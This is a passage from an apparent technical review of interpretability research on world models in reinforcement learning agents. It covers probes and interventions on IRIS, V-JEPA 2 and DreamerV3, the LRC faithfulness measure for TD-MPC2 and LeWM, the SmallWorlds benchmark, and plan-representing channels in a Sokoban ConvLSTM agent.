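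Zhang interprets the flat profile of IRIS to mean that the image encoder finds the objects and the transformer handles their motion. The claim about the encoder is well supported, but the one about the transformer is untested. Zhang probed for positions and scores but not for velocities, and a model needs the ball's velocity to predict where it will go.

### Pushing along a probe direction

Zhang also tried to find out whether IRIS uses the information that the probes had read. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations, along which the probe's prediction rises fastest. Zhang shifted the activations h of a middle layer in this direction:

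h′ = h + αŵ

Here ŵ is the vector of probe weights, scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the shift. Zhang measured the resulting change in the predicted next-token probabilities as a KL divergence. The correlation between α and the KL divergence was at least 0.96 for every variable, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a large enough shift in almost any direction will change a network's predictions, and a larger shift will usually change them more. For small shifts, the KL divergence normally grows with the square of the shift. Shifts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would then produce divergences proportional to 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, which have a correlation of 0.96 with the shifts. A random direction might therefore give the same result, and the paper reports no test with random directions.

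The KL divergence also measures only how much the predictions change, not what they change to. If a direction really represents the ball's horizontal position, a shift along it should make the model predict a ball further to the right and an unchanged paddle. The KL divergence could be just as large if the shift made the ball vanish from the model's predictions.

Zhang found that shifting activations by 40 along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the same shift along a ball direction. The size of the effect therefore depends on the direction, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the paddle. Activations may naturally vary more along one direction than the other, so the same shift could be small for one variable and extreme for the other.

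In a separate experiment with a better comparison, Zhang replaced each of the 16 image tokens in turn and found that the one covering the score and some of the bricks mattered most. Three ways of replacing the tokens gave nearly the same ranking. The experiment shows which part of the image is important, but not which fact about that part the model uses.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for such interventions. A change to the latent state should start the intended sequence of future events without disturbing unrelated facts. It should also have a different effect from no change, a random change and a change aimed at the wrong target.

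### Motion in video models

One direction may not be enough to control a variable. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) reports this for large video encoders, which learn by filling in or predicting missing parts of videos and do not choose actions. Joseph and colleagues trained probes on every layer to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as a video in which an object vanishes. In the V-JEPA 2 encoders, probe accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers, and declined towards the output.

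They also made simple videos of a rolling ball. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could reliably read its direction only from about a third of the way through the network.

To see how widely the network spreads information about the direction of motion, the researchers trained a probe to read it, removed the part of the activations that the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They could repeat this until they had removed about 40 to 50 dimensions. The network therefore stores the direction of motion with a lot of redundancy, at least for the videos they used, which showed only eight directions.

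Joseph and colleagues then changed the activations so that every probe would output a direction of 90 degrees. They checked the result with a separate probe trained on other videos. Before the change, this probe's output differed from 90 degrees by 83 degrees on average. The difference was still more than 50 degrees when the change was based on one to five of the original probes, but fell to 12 degrees with 20 probes. Changing a world model's activations along a single probe direction might similarly leave most of its information about a ball intact, so a weak effect would not prove that the model does not use that information.

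This test shows that the altered activations resemble those for a ball moving at 90 degrees. Because the score came from another probe rather than the model's output, it doesn't establish whether the model would predict such a ball.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

Another way to study what an agent uses is to find the part of its network that is sufficient for its behaviour. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, used an optimisation method to find small subnetworks, or circuits, that store and act on memories in DreamerV3. Some circuits preserved the agent's full performance with as little as 0.16% of its original parameters. Sobotka also used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%.

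The edits are evidence that the circuits affect what the agent does. Their small size is harder to interpret. Sobotka found that applying the circuits to partly trained agents could improve those agents. Selecting which parameters to keep can therefore add ability, much as training does, so a circuit that performs well may not be the one the full network relied on.

### Presence, use and the choice of question

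*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) tested whether a linear probe could read a physical parameter from a world model's latent state, and whether the model's forecasts depended on that parameter. It found that either could be true without the other.

A probe also tests only for the variable its designer chose. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, had language models move objects between containers. They probed for the full arrangement of the objects and for simpler facts that mattered to the goal, such as which object to move next. Models that did the task reasonably well tended to keep the goal-related facts rather than the full arrangement. Someone who probed only for the arrangement might have concluded that the models had no useful representation of the task.

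Li and colleagues point out that a successful probe can be ambiguous for a related reason. Earlier researchers had read the state of an Othello board from a network trained to predict legal moves. But one can work out most of the board from the list of legal moves, so the network may have represented only what it needed for its task.

The same could happen in CartPole. The decision boundary described earlier depends on a single weighted sum of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An agent that stored only this sum could still choose the right pushes. Probes for the angle and the angular velocity might get moderate scores, because both are related to the sum. Someone who probed only for the four state variables would not discover what the agent had stored.

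## Testing whether predicted states follow the real environment

A successful probe shows that a world model's latent state contains a fact about the present, such as the angle of a pole, but not that the model can predict how the angle will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider designed a test of both and applied it to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM.

### Faithful world models

They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

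- Dynamics equivariance: f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁
- State sufficiency: if two latent states are equal, the environment states behind them are equal too.

Here zₜ is the encoder's output for the observations so far, aₜ is the action and f̂ is the latent dynamics model. Equivariance means that encoding the observations so far and then predicting the effect of an action gives the same latent state as carrying out the action in the real environment and encoding the result. The conditions apply only after some fixed number of observations, because a single image does not show velocity.

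A model can be faithful even if its coordinates are hard to read. For example, the earlier model that stored the sum and difference of a cart's position and velocity meets both conditions.

The definition is much stricter than value equivalence. A CartPole model that merges the states with the lamp on and off violates state sufficiency, and one that always predicts the mirror image of the next state violates equivariance. Both models can still give the right values for an optimal policy. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose a strict definition because they wanted one that did not depend on the task. A faithful model would work for any task defined in terms of the environment state.

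### Latent rollout consistency

To measure equivariance, they encode the start of a recorded episode and compute a rollout from the recorded actions, without any further observations:

ẑ₀ = z₀, ẑₜ₊₁ = f̂(ẑₜ, aₜ)

The encoder separately processes the observations that really followed, which gives the target z_H after H steps. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) is the R² between targets and predictions across all test episodes:

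LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

A perfect model scores 100% on LRC at every horizon, and calculating the score does not require access to the true environment state. *world2vec* (2026) later adopted LRC as one of its measures.

LRC is the average R² across the coordinates of the latent state, weighted by each coordinate's variance. If one coordinate has a variance of 9 and an R² of 95%, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of −100%, LRC is 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 100 = 75.5%. A fairly good score can therefore hide a complete failure to predict a fact that accounts for little of the variation in the latent state.

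A model can also score well because its latent state has partly collapsed. Suppose the background colour differs between episodes but never changes within one. An encoder that kept only the colour would make prediction trivial, and LRC would be 100% even though the latent state contained nothing about the pole. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train nonlinear probes to decode the environment state. Accurate decoding is evidence of state sufficiency, but not proof, since a probe with a low average error may still confuse some rare states.

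LRC scores may not be comparable across models, because each model has its own latent space. As a check, the probes were used to convert predicted latent states into positions and velocities, which were then compared with the simulator's. The accuracy of these physical predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with LRC. Models trained from images tended to do somewhat better on the physical measure, but the ordering of the models stayed the same.

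### Three constructed failures

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested which measures detect which faults in a world model. They gave a planner the true CartPole simulator as its world model, with the task of swinging the pole up and balancing it, and then damaged the model in three ways. They added noise to the predicted transitions, mixed the state variables nonlinearly before adding that noise, or kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder.

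| | Noisy dynamics | Noisy dynamics, mixed coordinates | Noisy encoder, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Falls | Falls | Can stay high |
| Linear probe | Stays perfect | Poor even without noise | Stays high |
| Nonlinear probe | Stays perfect | Stays perfect | Stays high |
| LRC | Falls | Falls | Collapses |

The nonlinear probe did not detect any of the three faults. The linear probe did poorly with mixed coordinates, but this was unrelated to the noise. Measuring reward revealed the noisy dynamics but could fail to reveal the noisy encoder.

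LRC fell in every case, but the drop does not show which component caused it. LRC is sensitive to encoder noise because a small error at the start of a rollout can grow. The planner is probably less affected because it starts each new plan from a fresh observation. A low LRC can therefore result from a small encoder error that has little effect on control.

### Three agents on three tasks

The main study used three simulated tasks. In Pendulum and CartPole, the agent has to swing a pole upright and keep it there. In Reacher, it moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each type of model on each task, once from the true state variables and once from images, with four random seeds per combination. They then tested the models on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per task, with random actions that covered a wide range of states.

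TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 earned high rewards when trained from images, even though their rollouts were poor. These rollouts became inaccurate faster than rollouts from states and approached the accuracy of a baseline that predicts no change. Poorly encoded velocities may be one reason. Probe errors were mostly 0 to 7% of the shuffled control's for positions but 3 to 22% for velocities, and velocity errors were much larger in models trained from images than in models trained from states. Prediction errors were also largest when the cart or pole was moving fast.

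The CartPole results show how much the type of input matters. The rows with added velocity come from a later experiment.

| | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRC after 10 steps, states | 95.2% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| LRC after 10 steps, images | 63.8% | 29.6% | 96.7% |
| LRC after 10 steps, images and velocity | 37.9% | 80.8% | 99.6% |
| LRC after 30 steps, states | 81.9% | 83.4% | 99.9% |
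| Velocity error, states | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Velocity error, images | 9.5% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Velocity error, images and velocity | 8.1% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Reward, states | 871 | 878 | 757 |

The paper's abstract concludes that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This conclusion fits the models trained from images better than those trained from states. When trained from states, LeWM solved CartPole with an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and a velocity error below 1%, which is close to faithful by both measures. Its reward was only 151 when trained from images.

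The test episodes used random actions, which could have put TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 at a disadvantage because they had learned from their own behaviour, while half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore repeated the test on episodes produced by each model's own controller. LRC was the same or lower in every case but one, LeWM trained from images on Reacher, so unfamiliar test data do not explain the poor rollouts.

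### Reward and LRC across 30 tasks

They also tested a single TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters that had learned 30 tasks with 11 kinds of simulated body. Its inputs were state variables, and the test data came from the recordings used to train it. The rank correlation between reward and LRC after 30 steps was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On most tasks with a two-legged walker, the model earned nearly the maximum reward even though its LRC was close to zero. LRC tended to be lower for tasks with more state variables (rank correlation −0.53).

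These results show that poor rollouts are not limited to image inputs or to three small tasks. The correlation is weaker evidence, because 30 tasks are too few to rule out a modest relationship. It also compares different tasks, some of which may need much less prediction than others, so it doesn't show whether improving the model's LRC on a given task would improve reward on that task.

### Planning without the reward, value and policy networks

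The earlier test that removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks helps explain how TD-MPC2 succeeds with a poor dynamics model. Its normal planner looks only three steps ahead and relies on the value network to estimate the return beyond that. In the test, a replacement planner used a probe to decode each predicted latent state and chose actions whose predicted states were close to the goal.

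On Pendulum and CartPole, the replacement did little better than random actions when it looked ten or fewer steps ahead, and it had to look 20 to 50 steps ahead to swing the pole up. At those horizons, it earned about 900 of a possible 1,000 points with models trained from states, which matched the normal controller. With models trained from images, its score levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, looking just one step ahead was enough to earn about 950 points with either type of input.

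The removed networks therefore make the model's long rollouts unnecessary more than they correct them. The probe could have caused some of the drop, since it had learned to decode encoded states rather than predicted ones, although the models trained from states did well with the same kind of probe.

The value network may also contain knowledge of the environment. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recovered world models from the value estimates of agents trained on several goals. They found a rank correlation of 0.98 between an agent's performance and the accuracy of the recovered model. This is compatible with the correlation of −0.11 across the 30 tasks, because that correlation concerns TD-MPC2's separate dynamics model, not its value network. Training on a single task also places fewer constraints on what an agent's value estimates can encode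 about the environment.

### When the planner is at fault

LeWM relies entirely on its planner, so a low reward could mean the planner missed good action sequences that the model would have scored correctly.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie et al., 2026) found that this happens often with three other latent world models. Two of these models process actions in blocks of five. The standard planner samples the five actions independently, so they partly cancel out and the planner rarely tries a sustained push in one direction. When Yin and colleagues instead sampled one action per model step and repeated it throughout that step, failures over 1,188 episodes fell from 135 to 61, with the same models and the same number of rollouts. The search therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures, or at least 38% after allowing for chance.

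This flaw can't explain LeWM's low CartPole reward from images, because the model takes one action at a time in that task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tried several planners and reported the best result, and similar planners worked well with LeWM models trained from states. The model is therefore a more likely cause than the planner, although a better planner might still raise the score.

### Adding velocity

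Unlike state variables, images do not show velocity directly, and they are a complicated nonlinear function of the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested the effect of each difference separately on CartPole.

In the first experiment, they trained new models on both the images and the true velocities of the cart and pole. During a test rollout, the models received the velocities only at the start and had to predict everything after that. Adding the velocities greatly improved TD-MPC2's rollouts over ten steps and made LeWM's nearly perfect, as the table above shows. But TD-MPC2's predictions were still very poor after 30 steps, as shown in the earlier comparison of the two agents. Missing velocities therefore explain only part of the gap between images and states.

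DreamerV3's LRC fell, but its velocity error hardly changed, so the added information had apparently not reached its latent state in a usable form. Its result is therefore weak evidence about how much velocity matters. The suggested explanation is that the part of the network that encodes observations had access to the velocities, but the part that predicts without observations did not.

Better rollouts did not lead to much better control. TD-MPC2's reward changed little, and LeWM's rose only from 151 to 178, because its predictions still did not stay accurate for long enough to plan the whole swing-up.

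### Mixing the state variables

In the second experiment, they removed the images and passed CartPole's five state variables through a fixed mixing network before giving them to the models. There are five variables because the pole's angle is expressed as a sine and a cosine. The mixing network had up to three layers and was invertible, so its output contained the same information as the original variables.

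LeWM's reward and LRC both declined as the number of mixing layers increased. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or three. Position-decoding errors were small throughout, at about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two. The mixing network applies its nonlinear function only between layers, so a single layer is just a linear change of coordinates, and LeWM began to fail when the mixing became nonlinear.

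This failure shows that a model may fail to learn accurate dynamics even when its observations determine the state completely. The exact point of failure is less certain, because all the models at a given depth used the same mixing network, and another might have been easier or harder to undo.

### How far the results extend

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that all latent world models fail in these ways. They chose simple, deterministic tasks, reasoning that a model that cannot learn these is unlikely to learn harder ones. Success on these tasks would not have shown that a model could handle more complex environments.

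Both the definition and LRC would need to change for environments with random events. If the lamp beside the CartPole track is on at random 70% of the time, no model can predict its next state exactly, so none can satisfy equivariance while keeping track of the lamp. The best single prediction is a constant 0.7, which has an R² of zero, so a model that ignored the lamp would have a higher LRC than one that encoded it.

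A high LRC also doesn't show whether a model has learned general dynamics or memorised similar episodes. *Recovered or Memorized?* compared TD-MPC2 models of a pendulum with a simple memoriser, which finds the most similar recorded state and repeats what happened next. It trained five models in each of seven configurations and scored them on how closely their predicted paths followed the true path, ignoring differences in timing. A score of 1 is perfect, and predicting no movement scores 0.

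With the standard configuration, the models scored 0.58 after ten steps, and the memoriser scored 0.28. The models did significantly better than the memoriser in six of the seven configurations at ten steps, but in only two at five. After 25 steps, no configuration did significantly better than predicting no movement. The models had learned something that simple lookup could not reproduce, but their predictions were useful only for a limited time. As described earlier, they also failed to predict the effects of nudges to the pendulum's state.

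### SmallWorlds

A model that fails on CartPole may have learned the wrong dynamics for gravity, the link between cart and pole, or the effect of a push. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) makes such failures easier to diagnose with a benchmark of separate physical tasks. Its ten physics tasks include a ball in free fall, an elastic collision, a simple pendulum and a spinning top. There is no reward, and the models receive all the state variables, so neither a policy nor an image encoder affects the result. Some tasks allow direct checks of a physical law, such as comparing the kinetic energy before and after an elastic collision.

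They trained four types of model on randomly collected episodes: the recurrent dynamics model from DreamerV3, a transformer, a diffusion model, and MoSim, which learns how quickly each variable changes and adds up the changes over time. Each model received 10 true steps and then predicted the next 90. The table gives the mean squared errors for four kinds of motion and for the Atari game Pong. The units differ between rows, so only errors in the same row are comparable.

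| | DreamerV3's model | Transformer | Diffusion | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning top | 341.6 | 64.1 | 2.32 | 0.632 |
| Rolling cylinder | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.0018 | 0.0035 |
| Ball circling on a string | 0.823 | 0.978 | 0.018 | 0.0012 |
| Steady rotation | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 |
| Pong | 1,094.9 | 545.7 | 332.8 | 2,683.9 |

MoSim was by far the most accurate on steady rotation but the worst on Pong. Li and colleagues suggest that learning a system's rates of change suits smooth physical motion but not the abrupt changes in a video game. MoSim also had an advantage because its inputs were identified as positions or velocities, so its low error on rotation may reflect built-in assumptions about motion as much as anything it learned from the data.

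MoSim's errors were low over 90 steps but grew exponentially over longer rollouts, while the other models' errors grew less. For the spinning top, errors eventually fell, probably because the top stops moving and becomes easy to predict. Measuring error only at a single late step can therefore make a model look better than it is.

The benchmark lets researchers change conditions such as the range of starting speeds. Testing a model on speeds outside its training range would help show whether it had learned a general rule, but the published comparisons do not include such a test.

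### Does good control require a faithful model?

One reply to these findings is that an agent's world model doesn't need to be faithful to the environment. Hansen and colleagues and Grimm and colleagues both wanted models that are useful for planning, not complete. By that standard, a TD-MPC2 agent succeeds if it swings up the pole, even with a poor dynamics model.

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, state precisely what a planner needs. Let D(u) be the true cost of a plan u, such as its final distance from the goal, and let D̂(u) be the cost that the model predicts. If the planner picks the plan û with the lowest predicted cost, and u* is the best plan available, then

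D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2 × max |D̂(u) − D(u)|

where the maximum is over all the plans under consideration. Suppose every predicted cost is within 1 unit of the true cost. A plan with a true cost of 10 might then have a predicted cost of 11, while another with a true cost of 11.9 has a predicted cost of 10.9. The planner picks the wrong one and loses 1.9 units, but it can never lose more than 2.

This guarantee holds whatever other mistakes the model makes. A low average prediction error doesn't provide it, because the planner may consider actions that lead to states missing from the data. In experiments by You and colleagues, success rates differed by 14 percentage points between training runs, and one-step prediction error was essentially uncorrelated with success rate.

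A faithful model is sufficient for good planning, given a good enough search, but it is not necessary for any particular goal. A model that predicts costs well for one goal may predict them badly for a new one. A faithful model would contain the information needed to calculate costs for any goal that depends on the environment state.

Results on Atari games suggest that an agent can succeed with a world model that is useful only during that agent's training. Lu and colleagues extended their Pong experiment with frozen world models to 26 games for four of the agents. Policies trained inside the frozen models scored lower than the agents' own policies in 22 or 23 games for three agents, including DreamerV3, and in all 26 for the fourth. This may be because the models mainly generate extra training examples close to the agent's current behaviour, and new data keep correcting the models as that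 behaviour changes.

To test whether continual correction explains how agents perform well despite weak world models, Lu and colleagues froze the world models partway through training and let the policies continue to learn. Performance declined for DreamerV3 and the diffusion agent DIAMOND. A third agent showed only a weak effect, a fourth showed no decline, and the fifth showed no consistent pattern. Continual correction therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

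## Plans found inside a Sokoban agent

The tests in the previous section require rolling out a latent dynamics model, which a model-free agent doesn't have. Investigators instead have to look for predictions in the activations that determine the agent's actions. The most detailed search of this kind has been done on an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Two teams have read planned moves from the agent's memory and changed its behaviour by altering them, and one has traced part of the calculation that produces them.

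### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Moving into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares. The agent sees the whole board, and nothing happens at random.

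The agent is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its memory stores and outputs. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a grid, and the same small sets of weights, called kernels, update every position from its immediate neighbours.

Each layer of the DRC has a memory that holds 32 numbers for each square of the board. These numbers form 32 channels, each with one number per square. The usual version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. A final stage turns the result into a move and a value estimate. The agent trains only on reward.

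### Extra time to think

The first sign of planning was behavioural. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the solve rate of Guez's agent rose by 4.7% when the network processed the first observation ten times before acting.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of new levels. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks the entrance to a corridor with another box and target at the far end. The agent could solve at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but to do so it had to stand still for two steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and for three when it was 14.

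This pattern makes sense if information has to travel along the corridor before the agent can recognise the bad push. But extra time might also help an agent that follows a slow rule of thumb and doesn't consider future moves. Bush and colleagues therefore say an agent is planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. An agent can meet these conditions without a separate world model.

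### Probing for future moves

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether and in which direction the agent would next step onto each square, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off that square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. They found the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level and checking what it had done.

The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers at the square's own position in one layer, and larger ones used a 3 × 3 patch. Control probes received the same squares of the raw board.

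The F1 score for an answer combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer and what fraction of the true cases it finds. Averaging over the five answers keeps "never", which is correct for most squares, from dominating the score. A probe that always predicted "never" would score at most 0.2.

| Average F1 score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
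| Agent's steps, 3 × 3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes, 3 × 3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square control is easy to beat because the contents of a single square reveal little about where a box will go. The 3 × 3 control is fairer, and the memory probes still do far better. Widening the patch helped the memory probes much less than it helped the controls, which suggests that each position mainly stores the plan for its own square.

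The team also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict each action from one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes but did only slightly better than controls on the raw board. The agent therefore seems to store its plan as directions attached to squares of the board rather than as a list of moves.

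### Plans that grow and change

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first few ticks, some routes grew forward from boxes and others grew backward from targets, often several at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. It can be efficient because two short searches that meet in the middle examine fewer possibilities than one long search.

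Some plans also changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, they showed a longer route that avoided this. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then led one of the boxes to a different target.

The researchers also changed the board partway through a level. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels. Plans also formed on boards with no agent, although some later disappeared for reasons the researchers could not explain.

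These are selected examples, mostly from hand-built levels, and a changed arrow doesn't prove that the network evaluated the old route. A broader test used 1,000 levels in which the agent had to stand still for five steps. Over the 15 ticks of those steps, the probes predicted the agent's later behavior with steadily increasing accuracy, as expected if the network was refining a plan.

### Steering the agent

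Bush and colleagues edited these plans to test whether the agent uses them. A probe has a vector of 32 weights for each answer it can give. Adding the vector for "right" to the memory at a square should make the network represent a move to the right there.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's activations along the short route, and a vector for a direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar magnitude from untrained probes.

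| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than Zhang's shifts along probe directions in IRIS, because it includes random vectors as controls and checks for a particular change in behaviour. However, the controls' success rates varied widely from one untrained probe to another, so disturbing the memory at well-chosen squares is sometimes enough to divert the agent. The result for boxes in layer 1 is the least convincing.

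Another set of interventions made the agent play better. In 200 levels with blockable corridors, none of which the agent could solve without extra time, the team added one arrow to its memory indicating that it would later step into the corridor. This edit was highly successful in layer 2. The arrow did not specify what to do with the box beside the entrance, yet the agent pushed that box out of the way instead of into the corridor. The network apparently used the planned step to determine that the obvious push was a mistake.

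Bush and colleagues found similar, preliminary evidence in other networks trained on Sokoban. One was a DRC with nine layers and a single tick per move, which is close to an ordinary recurrent agent. Another was a ResNet, a feedforward network with no memory between moves, whose plans seemed to develop from layer to layer.

### Reading the plan without probes

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a different DRC with the same three layers and three ticks, trained for two billion steps. They looked at the activations of all 96 channels and could label most of the channels directly.

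| Group | Channels | What high or low activations represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move |
| Next action, across the board | 4 | The same move, copied to every square |
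| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

The first three groups make up 59 "path channels". The short-term ones represent moves in the next ten steps or so, and the long-term ones represent moves further ahead. The agent needs both because its plan may involve pushing one box right from a square and later pushing another box down from the same square. A long-term channel holds the later push, which moves to a short-term channel after the first push.

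Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels by erasing what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute activations from the current observation and the other channels. On medium-difficulty levels, erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To control for the number of channels, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the memory of the plan, but the other channels also matter.

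The researchers then edited channels to try to change the agent's next action, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box movement, using probes | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent movement, using probes | 20.7% |

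They conclude that probes give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, as well as to those that affect behaviour. The results for agent movement support this better than those for box movement, where the difference is less than four percentage points and the margins of error overlap. Agent-movement channels scored low partly because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push one. The next-action channels predictably scored near-perfectly, because they feed almost directly into the agent's choice of move.

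### How a path grows

Because the path channels have clear meanings, the kernels connecting them are easier to interpret. Suppose a box is on square b2 of the board below, the target is on d4, and column e is a wall. The arrows show one possible plan.

```
     a  b  c  d  e
1    .  .  .  .  #
2    .  →  →  ↓  #
3    .  .  .  ↓  #
4    .  .  .  T  #
```

The agent pushes the box right twice, walks round to d1 and pushes it down twice. In the network's memory, this plan consists of high activations at b2 and c2 in a "right" channel and at d2 and d3 in a "down" channel.

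The encoder starts the path at both ends. It activates "right" at b2, because the box is there, and "down" at d3, because a push down from there would put a box on the target. Suppose both activations are 1. The kernels then extend the path in three ways:

- A forward kernel copies "right" one square to the right. A box pushed right from b2 arrives at c2, where the agent could push it right again.
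- A backward kernel copies "down" one square up. A push down from d2 would bring a box to d3.
- A turn kernel passes activation from "right" at c2 to "down" at d2, since a box that arrives at d2 could change direction there.

Suppose the forward and backward kernels have a weight of 0.9 and the turn kernel has a weight of 0.4. These numbers are invented, but the real network also has larger weights for continuing straight than for turning. After one update, "right" at c2 is 0.9. At the next update, the two ends of the path meet at d2, where "down" receives 0.9 from d3 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 from c2, for a total of 1.26.

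The forward kernel also adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to "right" at d2, which would continue the path to the right. But the wall at e2 has a negative activation in that channel, say −1, and the backward kernel carries it one square to the left, adding −0.9 at d2. The total is −0.09, so the path does not continue into the wall. The real calculation also passes through the ConvLSTM's gates, which this example leaves out.

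The same process can remove a longer dead end, because each update carries the negative activation further back along the path. In an example that Taufeeque and colleagues traced on a 20 × 20 board, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction, continued straight, turned and hit a wall. Negative activation then spread back from the wall and weakened the path, until another branch from the junction replaced it and led to a solution. When they forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network drew a path straight through it.

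They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower because negative activation in those channels also has other uses, such as choosing between routes.

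The agent faces such a choice on the board above, since it could also push the box down column b and then right along row 4. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other, so if "right" is slightly stronger than "down" at b2, it suppresses "down" and only the first route stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between the competing channels left both routes active.

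This competition usually favours short routes because they connect first. To see whether the network prefers short routes for their own sake, the researchers gave it two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Its training reward included a penalty for every step, but the path activations did not seem to represent length. The test used only one level, so it shows how the network can choose the longer route but not how often it does.

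### How much of a transition model this is

The extension kernels encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative activations encode that boxes can't move through walls. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this knowledge of the environment as part of a learned transition model. The model-free agent developed this model because it was useful for earning reward.

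Their account also correctly predicted that strengthening the extension kernels would make paths reach further. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls, and on larger boards its path activations faded before the two ends could meet. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 allowed the network to solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, up from 15 × 15. Larger increases could make the activations chaotic.

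Both teams found much less than a full world model. Neither showed that the network could predict the whole board after an arbitrary series of moves, including moves the agent would never make. The kernels extend routes that might be useful, which doesn't require such a prediction. Taufeeque and colleagues also could not explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan. The 21 unlabelled channels may contain part of the answer.

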